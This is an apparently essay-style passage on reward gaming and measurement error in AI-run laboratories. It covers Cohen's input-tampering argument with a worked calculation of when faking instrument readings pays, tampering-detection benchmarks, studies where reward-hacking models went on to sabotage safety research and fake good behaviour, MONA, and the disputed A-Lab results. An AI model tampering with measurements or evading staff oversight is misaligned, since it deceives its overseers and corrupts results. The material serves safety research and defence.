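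Researchers could make six copies of an openly available, post-trained language model and leave one unchanged. They could train the second to predict a laboratory's raw readings and the third by reinforcement learning from measured results. They could train the fourth on the second copy's readings in shuffled order, to show how much of any change comes simply from training on numbers. The fifth would train on records in which the best results came from careless runs, and the sixth on the same records with a note explaining why each precaution was unnecessary. If only the fifth became less considerate, the cause would be what the records implied about people, as in the experiment with insecure code.

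Each copy would then face the same tests. Refusals are the obvious place to start, but a model can keep refusing to discuss bombs while its other judgements shift. *Value Drifts* (2025) offers a way to detect this, by estimating how likely a model is to take each stance on a disputed topic:

drift = probability of the stance after training − probability before

If a model favoured stopping an experiment to protect a technician in 80% of cases before training and 60% afterwards, its drift would be −0.20. The researchers would also have to put every copy, including the one that got no further training, in charge of a simulated laboratory, because what a model writes about safety is a poor guide to what it does with a robot arm. They would need to repeat each training run several times, since fine-tuning makes safety scores less consistent. They would also need to check that a copy which seems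 harmless hasn't just become incompetent.

The amount of training also matters, so Neon's developers could save a copy of it every few weeks and run the same tests on each. If its conduct held steady for a year while its chemistry improved, that would be strong evidence against the fear that training on measurements erodes human values. Without the saved copies, a slow decline would be harder to notice because each version would seem much like the one before.

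## Whether an AI can game a reward that comes from an instrument

A hardness tester presses a small diamond tip into a piece of metal and measures the dent. Harder metal dents less, and an agent can't change that by flattering a human judge. This is much of the appeal of the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose. But an agent that trains on hardness receives only the tester's reading, which can rise without the metal getting any harder.

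Suppose the agent in the invented alloy laboratory learns to heat its samples so that a thin, hard crust forms over a soft interior. This is ordinary specification gaming, because the tester works properly and correctly measures the hard surface. If the agent instead leaves a hard calibration block under the tip where the sample should be, it is tampering with the measurement, much like Byrnes's fitness assistant with its paint shaker. Measurement tampering makes the readings look good without improving what they are meant to measure.

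### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to take control of its own reward. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He starts with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

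The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. It could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both explanations predict every past reward perfectly, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. An easy experiment will distinguish them: the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will always follow the paper, because it reaches the agent through the camera.

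Once an agent learns that its reward is whatever number the camera records, it no longer has a reason to improve the world. It gets the most reward by showing the camera a 1 and stopping anyone from interfering.

Engineers could try telling the agent that the paper doesn't count, perhaps by pressing a button whenever a reward is wrong. Cohen points out that a slightly longer explanation of the reward, "what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", would then fit all the data. He thinks it might be worth studying whether enough complications like this would lead an agent to reject this kind of explanation.

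The same choice arises in the alloy laboratory. Suppose an honest day's work earns the agent a reward of 4. A day with the calibration block under the tip earns 10 if reward depends on the reading, and nothing if it depends on the metal. The agent has *N* days left and believes with probability *p* that reward depends on the reading. If it spends a day trying the block and then does whatever has turned out to pay best,

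expected reward = *p* × 10*N* + (1 − *p*) × 4(*N* − 1)

Honest work throughout would earn 4*N*. With 100 days left and *p* at 50%, trying the block is worth 698 and honest work is worth 400. In fact, trying it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 4 ÷ (6*N* + 4), or about 0.7%. With only one day left, *p* would have to be above 40%. An agent with a long future therefore has reason to test even a theory it considers very unlikely. (All these numbers are invented.)

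The calculation leaves out intervention by the staff. If they had a better than 60% chance of catching the agent at once and switching it off, honest work would yield more expected reward, even for an agent that knew its reward followed the reading. The agent could also try to lower that chance, which extends the argument from a misplaced calibration block to a struggle for power.

### Which assumptions people dispute

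Cohen sets out six assumptions and accepts that some of them can fail.

| Assumption | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | The task is narrow enough to do well from habit |
| It plans rationally and tests theories when that pays | Its designers deliberately built it otherwise, as Cohen has done in theory |
| It doesn't start out nearly certain that reward depends on the world | It plays chess, and "I get reward for winning" is by far the simplest theory |
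| Experiments are cheap | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| Some way of seizing control of the reward exists | It can take very few kinds of action |
| It can beat people who try to stop it | It isn't much more capable than they are |

Cohen needs the last two assumptions because he expects people to shut down any agent that appears to misbehave. He therefore doubts that an agent too weak to take over would tamper. That seems right for tampering people can see. But an automated tester might go unchecked for weeks, and leaving a block under its tip doesn't require power over anyone, so a laboratory could have a tampering problem long before it had an agent able to take over.

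The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has raised a more basic objection. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward, and this doesn't have to produce an agent that wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It was pursuing neither the coin nor the score, so Cohen's two explanations don't cover everything an agent might learn.

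Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, o3 and its newer models came to reason more about how their tasks were rewarded and graded, which gives Cohen a little support.

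A model can think about its grader without working for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues test whether a model is working for approval by giving it contrasting beliefs about what its grader wants and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A laboratory could do the same by having one copy of its agent believe that staff score alloys on the tester's reading alone, and another believe that they cut every sample open. If only the first copy made crusted alloys, it would be working for the score.

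### Gaming without any plan

An optimiser can game a measurement without any theory about its reward. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described an experiment in which a computer bred electronic circuits on real hardware, repeatedly keeping the variants that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. They wanted an oscillator, but one of the successful circuits was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on. The reading was correct, since the output did oscillate, but the researchers hadn't thought to rule out a radio.

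A second well-known case is from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences. People watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed better at grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Although people judged the clips, they depended on a single camera. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

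Self-driving laboratories offer many similar opportunities. A bubble can scatter light, a dirty sample holder can add to the signal, and a detector at its maximum gives the same reading for a good sample and an excellent one. There seem to be no published accounts of a laboratory's optimiser exploiting such a fault. This may be because it rarely happens, or because staff fix the fault without publishing anything about it.

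The closest evidence is about mislabelled records. In *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, Liang and Liu (2026) swapped some real measurements of fluorescent proteins so that a group of poor proteins appeared good. They then replayed a search in which an optimiser picked 500 proteins from 45,520. Random picks would have included about 3 from the poor group, but the optimiser picked between 36 and 47 on average, depending on the model it used. When Liang and Liu swapped the same number of measurements at random, the optimiser picked almost none from that group.

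The error was accidental, and the optimiser worked as it should. But the experiment shows how strongly systematic faults steer a search. Bubbles that appeared at random would mostly add noise. If they always formed at high flow rates and always raised the reading, an optimiser would probably settle on high flow rates, and its records would look like steady progress.

### Detecting tampering from what a model knows

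A model that plans well enough to tamper may also contain information about the tampering. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera would still show a diamond. The AI's world model may represent the theft even though the people watching can't see it.

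The box-and-camera problem also makes it difficult to train the AI to answer questions honestly, because people can reward only the answers they can check. The AI could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera. Both earn full reward whenever the camera is right, but their answers differ when it is wrong, and people then don't know which answer to reward.

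*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into four tests for language models. Each test has a trusted set of examples, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes all indicate a success that didn't happen. A detection method gets the measurements but never the true answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the probability that it ranks a real success above a fake one, so guessing scores 50%.

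| Task | Measurements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program runs? | Its shine, its hardness and a printed list of contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Did the AI in a story earn the profit it promised? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transaction records | Three methods beat the baselines |
| Did a piece of text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Three features of the edited text | Two methods beat the baselines |
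| Is a program correct? | Its test results | The baselines did better than the new methods |

No method matched a model trained on the true answers. One of the better methods trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since something odd must have happened there. It then applies the classifier to cases where the measurements all agree. Another looks for successes that seem unlike the trusted ones.

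The methods did worst where the model predicted the measurements least accurately. Its predictions of individual measurements scored 0.97 for the vault and 0.77 for the programs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A model that predicts measurements poorly is unlikely to contain much information about why a measurement is wrong.

A laboratory could build a trusted set from runs that people watched. The benchmarks are quite different from that situation, because they consist of text and the researchers constructed the false measurements themselves instead of training an AI that tampered. Methods like these also don't work for a small statistical model such as the one in the silver-film laboratory, which has no representation of its detectors to search. Laboratories that use simple optimisers will therefore have to check the samples.

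### Cheating that spreads to other conduct

An AI that learns to game its reward may produce bad results and also start to misbehave in other ways. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on the company's own coding tasks, which had flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem, for example by exiting before its tests ran. The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and fake good behaviour, although the training had not rewarded any of this.

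The most reliable fix the study found was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but its misconduct mostly doesn't spread to other situations, presumably because it no longer learns that it is a system that breaks rules.

Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but how far this led to other misconduct varied. In one test, a trading assistant gains influence if a human manager gets caught breaking the rules. One small model that had learned to cheat framed an innocent manager 65% of the time. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters,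 barely changed when it learned to cheat from hints in its instructions.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Inoculation prompting kept misconduct close to the level of models that had never cheated, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it.

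Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and defended that opinion in debate. Yet once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't read the documents. Stories of well-behaved AI helped Tice and colleagues' models, but documents may work less well when they contradict something a model has already learned, and asking the model about its beliefs won't necessarily reveal the failure.

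### From code to laboratories

Cheating is unusually easy to learn in coding, because attempts are quick and the models in both replications had already read about the available tricks. An agent that waits two days for each alloy will stumble on far fewer. Mistakes with instruments are also more serious, and those that cause damage tend to be noticed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a bad command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

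But much of a modern instrument is software. The path from the dent to the reward may include a camera, a program that measures the dent in the image, a data file and a script that turns the file into a score. An agent that writes code could alter the last three without touching the metal, and the coding results apply almost directly to those three.

A laboratory can also create pressure to cheat by accident. Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests rejected honest solutions, and a badly set threshold that rejects good alloys would create the same pressure. A model can also learn to cheat from old records. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that a model can learn to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples it imitates contain cheating, and that reinforcement learning then amplifies the habit and spreads it to other kinds of task. In a log of 10,000 experiments, 1% would be 100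 runs in which somebody had slightly altered a reading.

Whether misconduct spreads probably depends on the model and how it interprets the trick. A Gaussian process that steers an experiment toward bubbles has no other behavior to corrupt. A language model has been trained on many accounts of scientific fraud, and swapping a calibration block closely resembles fraud, so learning to do it might lead to other misconduct. If the same model merely settles on a flow rate that happens to make bubbles, the result is probably just bad data. The insecure-code experiments support this, because stating a teaching purpose prevented the wider misconduct. Nobody seems to have tested for the same effect with an instrument.

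### Other instruments and hidden tests

The most obvious defence is to measure the alloy in more than one way. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alloys are hard enough. The tester passes all 10, but it also passes 5% of the rest, or about 50 soft ones, so only one in six alloys that pass is hard enough. Staff then cut each passing sample in half and test the inside. If this second test also passes 5% of soft alloys, but for unrelated reasons, about 2.5 soft ones remain and 80% of the alloys that pass both tests are hard enough. If the two tests share a weakness, so that half of the soft alloys that pass the first also pass the second, only 29% are hard enough. A second tester of the same design would help very little, because it would press on the same crust.

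Cutting samples open takes time and destroys them. Some cross-checks take less effort, because many experiments produce useful readings along the way. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) describes software that uses these intermediate "proxy measurements" to decide what to do next. The same readings could also help catch a final result that doesn't fit with them. But if they count towards the reward, the agent has a reason to push them up too.

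For this reason, some tests should stay out of the agent's reach, and their results should not affect its reward or its data. Such tests make persistent gaming fairly easy to catch. If an agent fakes 30% of its samples and staff secretly cut open one in twenty, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one fake within 100 samples.

If a test is hidden, the agent can't learn from what may be the best measurement available. The test can also become less reliable, as Kumar and Garrabrant would expect, if staff keep retraining the agent until its faked results pass.

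Quality checks need similar care because repeated attempts make a bad measurement more likely to pass. In one exchange in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a laboratory agent passes a result to the optimiser only if the measurement meets a quality standard. One sample has failed twice because a peak in its reading was too wide, and when the operator asks for another try, the agent agrees to a third and final attempt. This is normal laboratory practice, but if a bad measurement has a 10% chance of passing each time, three attempts raise the chance to about 27%. An agent with a stake in the result and no limit on retries would eventually get a bad measurement through.

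### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can try to remove the agent's reason to interfere with the instrument, instead of guarding it. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to work out which designs do this. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an idealised agent that eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward. That might suit an agent that answers questions in a sealed room, but it is hard to see how it would suit one that runs a furnace.

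MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is closer to something a laboratory could use. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed what an agent's training takes into account:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected reward from all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + a supervisor's approval of this step

The supervisor estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what it leads to.

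In the alloy laboratory, an agent might first prepare the tester and then test a sample. Suppose proper calibration earns 2 points of approval and leads to an accurate reading worth 4, while leaving the block in place earns no approval and leads to a reading worth 10. Ordinary training favours leaving the block, because the total reward is 10 rather than 6. MONA favours calibration, because only the approval counts when the agent prepares the tester, and calibration earns 2 points rather than 0. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the block as a trick, as long as they see no point in leaving it there.

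Farquhar and colleagues tested the MONA training method in a simple simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that leaves the camera alone scores once. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera and then scored twice, but the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. The ordinarily trained model had a higher measured score than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on tests it never saw.

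Approval has to come before the outcome. In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided whether to lend. Ordinary training led it to use nationality despite a monitor, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based approval on how the decision turned out, the model used nationality again. A laboratory supervisor would make the same mistake by approving any adjustment to the tester that was followed by better readings.

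This brings back the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to escape, but only in part, because MONA still allows measured rewards within a step. If an agent proposes a strange alloy and the laboratory makes and tests it in one step, the agent gets full credit for the alloy's strength, whatever the metallurgist thought beforehand. MONA gives up long plans whose early stages make no sense to anyone. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would probably never have found AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time. In early 2025 they thought this loss too great to justify using MONA on the systems of the day, except where people couldn't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

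The protection also depends on the length of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. If a laboratory treats an overnight run of several hundred commands as one step, the agent can disturb the tester and collect the reward within that step, so the protection fails. Shorter steps require more approvals from people who already have too much to read.

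MONA also does not prevent the crusted alloy, because it takes only one step to make and gives a high reading immediately, so someone still has to cut the sample open to check it.

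## Whether experiments and observations correct a system's mistakes

Silver and Sutton expect experiments to correct an AI's false beliefs, much as experiments corrected those of physicists. If a model predicts that an alloy will hold and the alloy snaps, training on that result should improve the next prediction. But this works only if the system runs an experiment that can reveal the mistake, the instrument gives a sound reading, and someone or something interprets that reading correctly. An honest system can fail at any of these points and keep failing over thousands of experiments.

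### Forty-one new materials in 17 days

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic compounds from powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that in 17 days it made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. They looked for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that didn't appear in the main database of measured structures. For each target, a model trained on about 33,000 published procedures proposed up to five recipes, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. The laboratory ran 353 experiments.

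Software then had to infer what each sample contained from the angles at which the sample scattered X-rays. Periodic later trained Neon to do the same task. The software judged each pattern of peaks in two steps.

1. Identify. A neural network compared the pattern with simulated patterns for known compounds of the same elements and for the target. The laboratory had no measurement of the target, so that pattern came from the computed structure. The network ran 100 times, each time with a random half of some of its connections switched off, and the most frequent answer won.
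2. Fit. A second program adjusted a calculated pattern until it matched the measured one as closely as possible, a method called Rietveld refinement. It then estimated how much of the sample each compound made up.

If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory counted the attempt as a success and moved on. Otherwise, it could try another recipe.

Agreement among the 100 runs showed that the network was consistent, but not that the right compound was on its list. The second program had learned by reinforcement learning to shrink the gap between the calculated and measured patterns, a grounded reward of the kind Silver and Sutton recommend. But several compounds can produce nearly the same pattern, so a small gap doesn't prove the program has found the right one.

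### What other chemists found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections online soon after the paper came out. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and more than one problem with some of them. They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

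| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are arranged as predicted, and a known compound has the same elements in a random arrangement | 24 |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns whether a crystal's atoms are ordered. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, some elements share positions at random. Many real compounds are disordered, but the Materials Project lists only ordered crystals because its calculations can't handle a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. An ordered version of a familiar compound can therefore look like a new compound in the database.

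One target had three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, in a fixed arrangement that should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak and closely resembled that of a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

In other cases, X-rays could hardly have settled the question. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically. One predicted compound of lead, tin and antimony therefore has virtually the same X-ray pattern as a known disordered compound.

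Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. Their stronger objection is that the A-Lab looked for evidence that its target was present but didn't also try to explain each pattern using known compounds that the same ingredients could form. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that many of the laboratory's supposedly different products had identical patterns.

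### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but wrote that the team's objective was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it does little to support the claim about new materials, which depends on the analysis.

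The formal correction came in January 2026, according to Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. (These 36 are not the same set that Leeman and colleagues examined, although the number happens to match.)

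The corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are disordered. So the laboratory may have made most of its targets, but other chemists had already made many of them. The original claim of 41 discoveries no longer holds. The team and its critics still disagree about how good the evidence is. Outside reviewers assessed the team's new fits, which address some of the criticism but use the same X-ray measurements as before.

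### How the A-Lab graded its own results

The robots worked well, but the judgement of what they had made was a weak point because the laboratory's software graded the laboratory's own predictions and used the grades to choose the next step. The laboratory could try again after a failure, which could reveal that the grade was wrong, but it stopped after a success, so any mistaken success stayed in the records.

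Both the software and the people checking its results contributed to the problem. When the automatic fit was poor, the team analysed the pattern by hand. If they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a good match as a success. Leeman and colleagues describe this as changing the prediction to suit the data. The human check missed the problem because, like the automatic fit, it tested whether the pattern could fit the target.

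Mechanical faults are much easier to notice than misread data. Sisson reported in Scientific American in June 2026 that when a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab at night, the line stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student then checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault from bed. A misread X-ray pattern doesn't stop the line. Because the laboratory now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, such a mistake can affect many more results before anyone finds it.

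The A-Lab group has since written software that looks for rival explanations. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of known compounds and reports every combination that fits the data well. The group first tested it on 20 mixtures of known powders. With eight-minute scans, it identified all 20 correctly, and a widely used commercial program identified 18.

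They then tried 20 products of real reactions in the A-Lab, where nobody knew the right answers for certain. A human expert accounted for every peak in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and the commercial program in 7. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, which probably made their results more alike. Accounting for every peak is also easier than getting the right answer, as the lead, tin and antimony compound shows.

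Dara is most useful when the data fit more than one answer. For one sample, it found two possible compounds of manganese, chromium and oxygen that are barely distinguishable in a scan of a few minutes. It reported both, leaving a person or another instrument to choose between them. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group's updated process sends ambiguous results to a human expert. At the 2023 pace of about 21 experiments a day, the expert could keep up even if a quarter of the results were ambiguous. At several times that pace, the expert's review would limit how fast the lab could work.

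Other groups have made the same mistake since. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that proposes new materials, suggested a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and researchers made a disordered form of it. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) found that the compound wasn't new and that MatterGen's training data had included it. The synthesis showed only that chemists could make a material they already knew how to make, though it had seemed to confirm that MatterGen could invent one.

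### Experiments that a laboratory never runs

A misread pattern can also affect which experiments happen later. The A-Lab keeps a database of the reactions it has observed and skips any recipe whose outcome it can already work out from them. Szymanski and colleagues found that this can cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. But a false entry could rule out a good recipe, and the laboratory would then never run the experiment that would reveal the error.

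Any system that tests mainly what it expects to succeed has a version of this problem. Suppose the invented alloy laboratory from earlier has ten recipes. Its model considers five of them promising, and its strength predictions for those are each off by 2%. Its predictions for the other five are each off by 10%, so its average error is 6%. The laboratory tests one recipe to check the model, and 90% of the time it picks a promising one. The error it should expect to find is

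0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

The model looks more than twice as accurate as it is, although every measurement was correct.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to correct for this by giving more weight to results the system was unlikely to collect. For a single test,

weight = 1 ÷ (number of recipes × chance of picking this one)

Each promising recipe had an 18% chance, so its weight is 1 ÷ (10 × 0.18), or about 0.56. Each of the others had a 2% chance and gets a weight of 5. The expected error is now

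0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 10% = 6%

which is the true average. For a series of tests, the weights need a further adjustment, because the laboratory won't test the same recipe twice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the adjusted estimate is right on average, whatever rule picks the tests, as long as every untested recipe has some chance of selection.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one case. Here, a single test gives a weighted error of either 1.1% or 50%, so the laboratory would need many tests to get a stable estimate.

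The correction depends on every recipe having a chance of being tested, because no formula can recover information about recipes that the laboratory always avoids. Suppose the laboratory never tests an unpromising recipe. Each promising one then has a 20% chance of being tested and a weight of 0.5. The uncorrected error is 2%, the corrected error is 1% and the true error is still 6%, so the correction has made the estimate worse.

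Many acquisition rules work this way because they always pick the option with the highest score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time. If the alloy laboratory did this for one test in ten, each recipe would have at least a 1% chance of being the first choice. But the random tests would often go to recipes the laboratory expects to be poor, which is hard to justify to its funders.

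Correcting the bias doesn't always produce a better model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, it helped when the model was a straight line but slightly hurt most of the neural networks. Neural networks tend to fit their training data too closely, which makes them look better than they are. The selection rules in these experiments favoured difficult examples, which made the networks look worse, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

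A laboratory that favours likely successes may not get this benefit. If its model is most accurate on the options it ranks highest, both errors make the model look better than it is. The correction might then help more than it did in these experiments, but the researchers didn't test that case. They recommend the correction for evaluating a finished model, where it has little downside.

### Errors that more data can't remove

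Weighting deals with which measurements a system has, but it assumes that each measurement is right. With a systematic error, the bias in this equation isn't zero:

reading = truth + bias + random noise

Suppose the laboratory's strength gauge reads 20 megapascals too high and varies at random by about 10. Averaging 100 readings of one alloy reduces the random error to about 1 megapascal, because that error falls with the square root of the number of readings, but the average is still about 20 too high. Anyone who estimated the error in the average from the spread of the readings would put it at only about 1 megapascal.

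A model that trains only on the gauge can't discover the bias either. Readings that average 1,020 could come from an alloy with a strength of 1,000 and a gauge that reads 20 too high, or from an alloy with a strength of 1,020 and a perfect gauge. For any number *c*,

(truth + *c*) + (bias − *c*) = truth + bias

so every way of dividing the reading into truth and bias predicts the same data and gets the same training score. The model can become excellent at predicting the gauge without ever getting a sign that the gauge is wrong.

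A second gauge helps, because the truth cancels out when you subtract one reading from the other:

difference between readings = bias of first gauge − bias of second gauge (plus noise)

If the gauges' readings differ by 20, at least one gauge is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. If the gauges share the same fault, their readings match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Measuring a test piece of known strength would show which gauges are wrong in either case.

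Some biases do little harm. If the gauge adds 20 to every reading, the strongest alloy still gets the highest one. A bias causes problems when it differs between the things being compared, for example because the laboratory replaced its gauge halfway through. Oceanographers had this problem on a much larger scale.

### The ocean that seemed to cool

In 2006 John Lyman, Josh Willis and Gregory Johnson reported that the upper ocean had cooled rapidly between 2003 and 2005. This was surprising because the ocean absorbs most of the excess heat from global warming, and Willis had earlier documented a decade of ocean warming. Willis at first thought the cooling was a temporary "speed bump", according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Correcting Ocean Cooling*.

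Many of the measurements came from Argo, an international fleet of robotic floats. The floats measure temperature, pressure and salinity down to 2,000 metres, then surface and send the results to a satellite. Other measurements came from expendable probes that ships drop into the sea on a wire.

The cooling was well outside the researchers' margin of error, which allowed for unmeasured parts of the ocean but not for faulty instruments. In *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"*, Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2007) reported two systematic biases, both substantially larger than that margin.

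The first was in a small group of floats with one particular combination of body and sensor. Argo warned users that these floats might be assigning their readings to the wrong pressure, and so to the wrong depth. Suppose the water is 15 °C at 200 metres and 14 °C at 250 metres. A float that labels its reading from 250 metres as 200 metres makes the ocean look a degree too cold, even though its thermometer works perfectly. (The temperatures are invented.)

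The second bias was in the probes. Researchers infer a probe's depth from its expected falling speed and the time since it hit the water. If a probe sinks more slowly than expected, it is shallower than recorded, so the water at the recorded depth seems warmer than it is. In a fuller study the following year, Willis and other researchers described the probes' warm bias as smaller than the floats' cold bias but more widespread.

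A warm bias can contribute to false cooling if the mix of instruments changes, and the floats were taking over from the probes during these years. Suppose the probes read 0.05 °C too warm, the floats average 0.02 °C too cold and the ocean doesn't change at all. If probes supply 80% of the data at first and 20% later, the average error goes from

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × (−0.02) = +0.036 °C

to

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (−0.02) = −0.006 °C

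and the ocean appears to have cooled by 0.042 °C. More floats would have made the false trend more precise.

The mistake came to light as more data arrived. Willis was looking at a map on which almost the whole Atlantic had turned impossibly cold, and NASA recounts that he told his wife, "I think ocean cooling isn't real." He then turned to satellites that measure the height of the sea. Water expands as it warms, so

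change in sea level = expansion from warming + water added from land

The satellites don't use the floats' pressure sensors, so they couldn't have the same fault. Willis told NASA Earth Observatory that he compared the two kinds of data and identified a fairly small number of floats whose readings were much too cold. He then found the bias in the probes.

Takmeng Wong's team at NASA's Langley Research Center had reached the same conclusion by another method, studying the balance between the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere. If the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off, most of the difference goes into the ocean.

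Other observations corrected this error, but more readings from the same floats would not have. A model trained only on the float and probe data, with no record of which instrument took each reading, would have learned that the ocean was cooling.

### Weather models that learn from raw observations

Conventional weather forecasting carries out a similar cross-check many times a day. A forecasting centre starts from a recent forecast and compares each new reading with it:

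reading − forecast = sensor bias + random noise − forecast error

Weather forecasting software rejects readings that differ wildly from the forecast. If one satellite's readings differ from the forecast in the same way all over the world, the sensor is probably at fault, so the software estimates the bias and subtracts it. Readings from more trusted instruments, such as weather balloons, help keep the software from treating forecast errors as sensor errors. People designed these checks and the physics equations that produce the forecast.

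Some AI models leave out much of this machinery. GraphDOP, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts described in December 2024, learns only from observations, without physics-based forecasts or reconstructions of past weather. It learns how satellite readings relate to later readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The centre reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead.

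Aardvark Weather, presented in *Nature* in 2025, also starts each forecast from observations. It beat the main US forecasting system on many measures while using about a tenth as much input data. But it learned largely from ERA5, the same European reconstruction that WindBorne used, whose makers had already applied conventional checks to the underlying readings. Aardvark is therefore good evidence that a model can start a forecast without those checks, but weaker evidence that it can learn without them.

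A model like GraphDOP can compensate for some faulty sensors without anyone diagnosing the fault. Suppose a satellite reads 2 °C too warm throughout the training data. If balloons pass through the same air, the model can learn that their readings are 2 °C lower and predict the balloon readings correctly. In this case the data correct a systematic error because the model also has to predict readings from a second kind of instrument.

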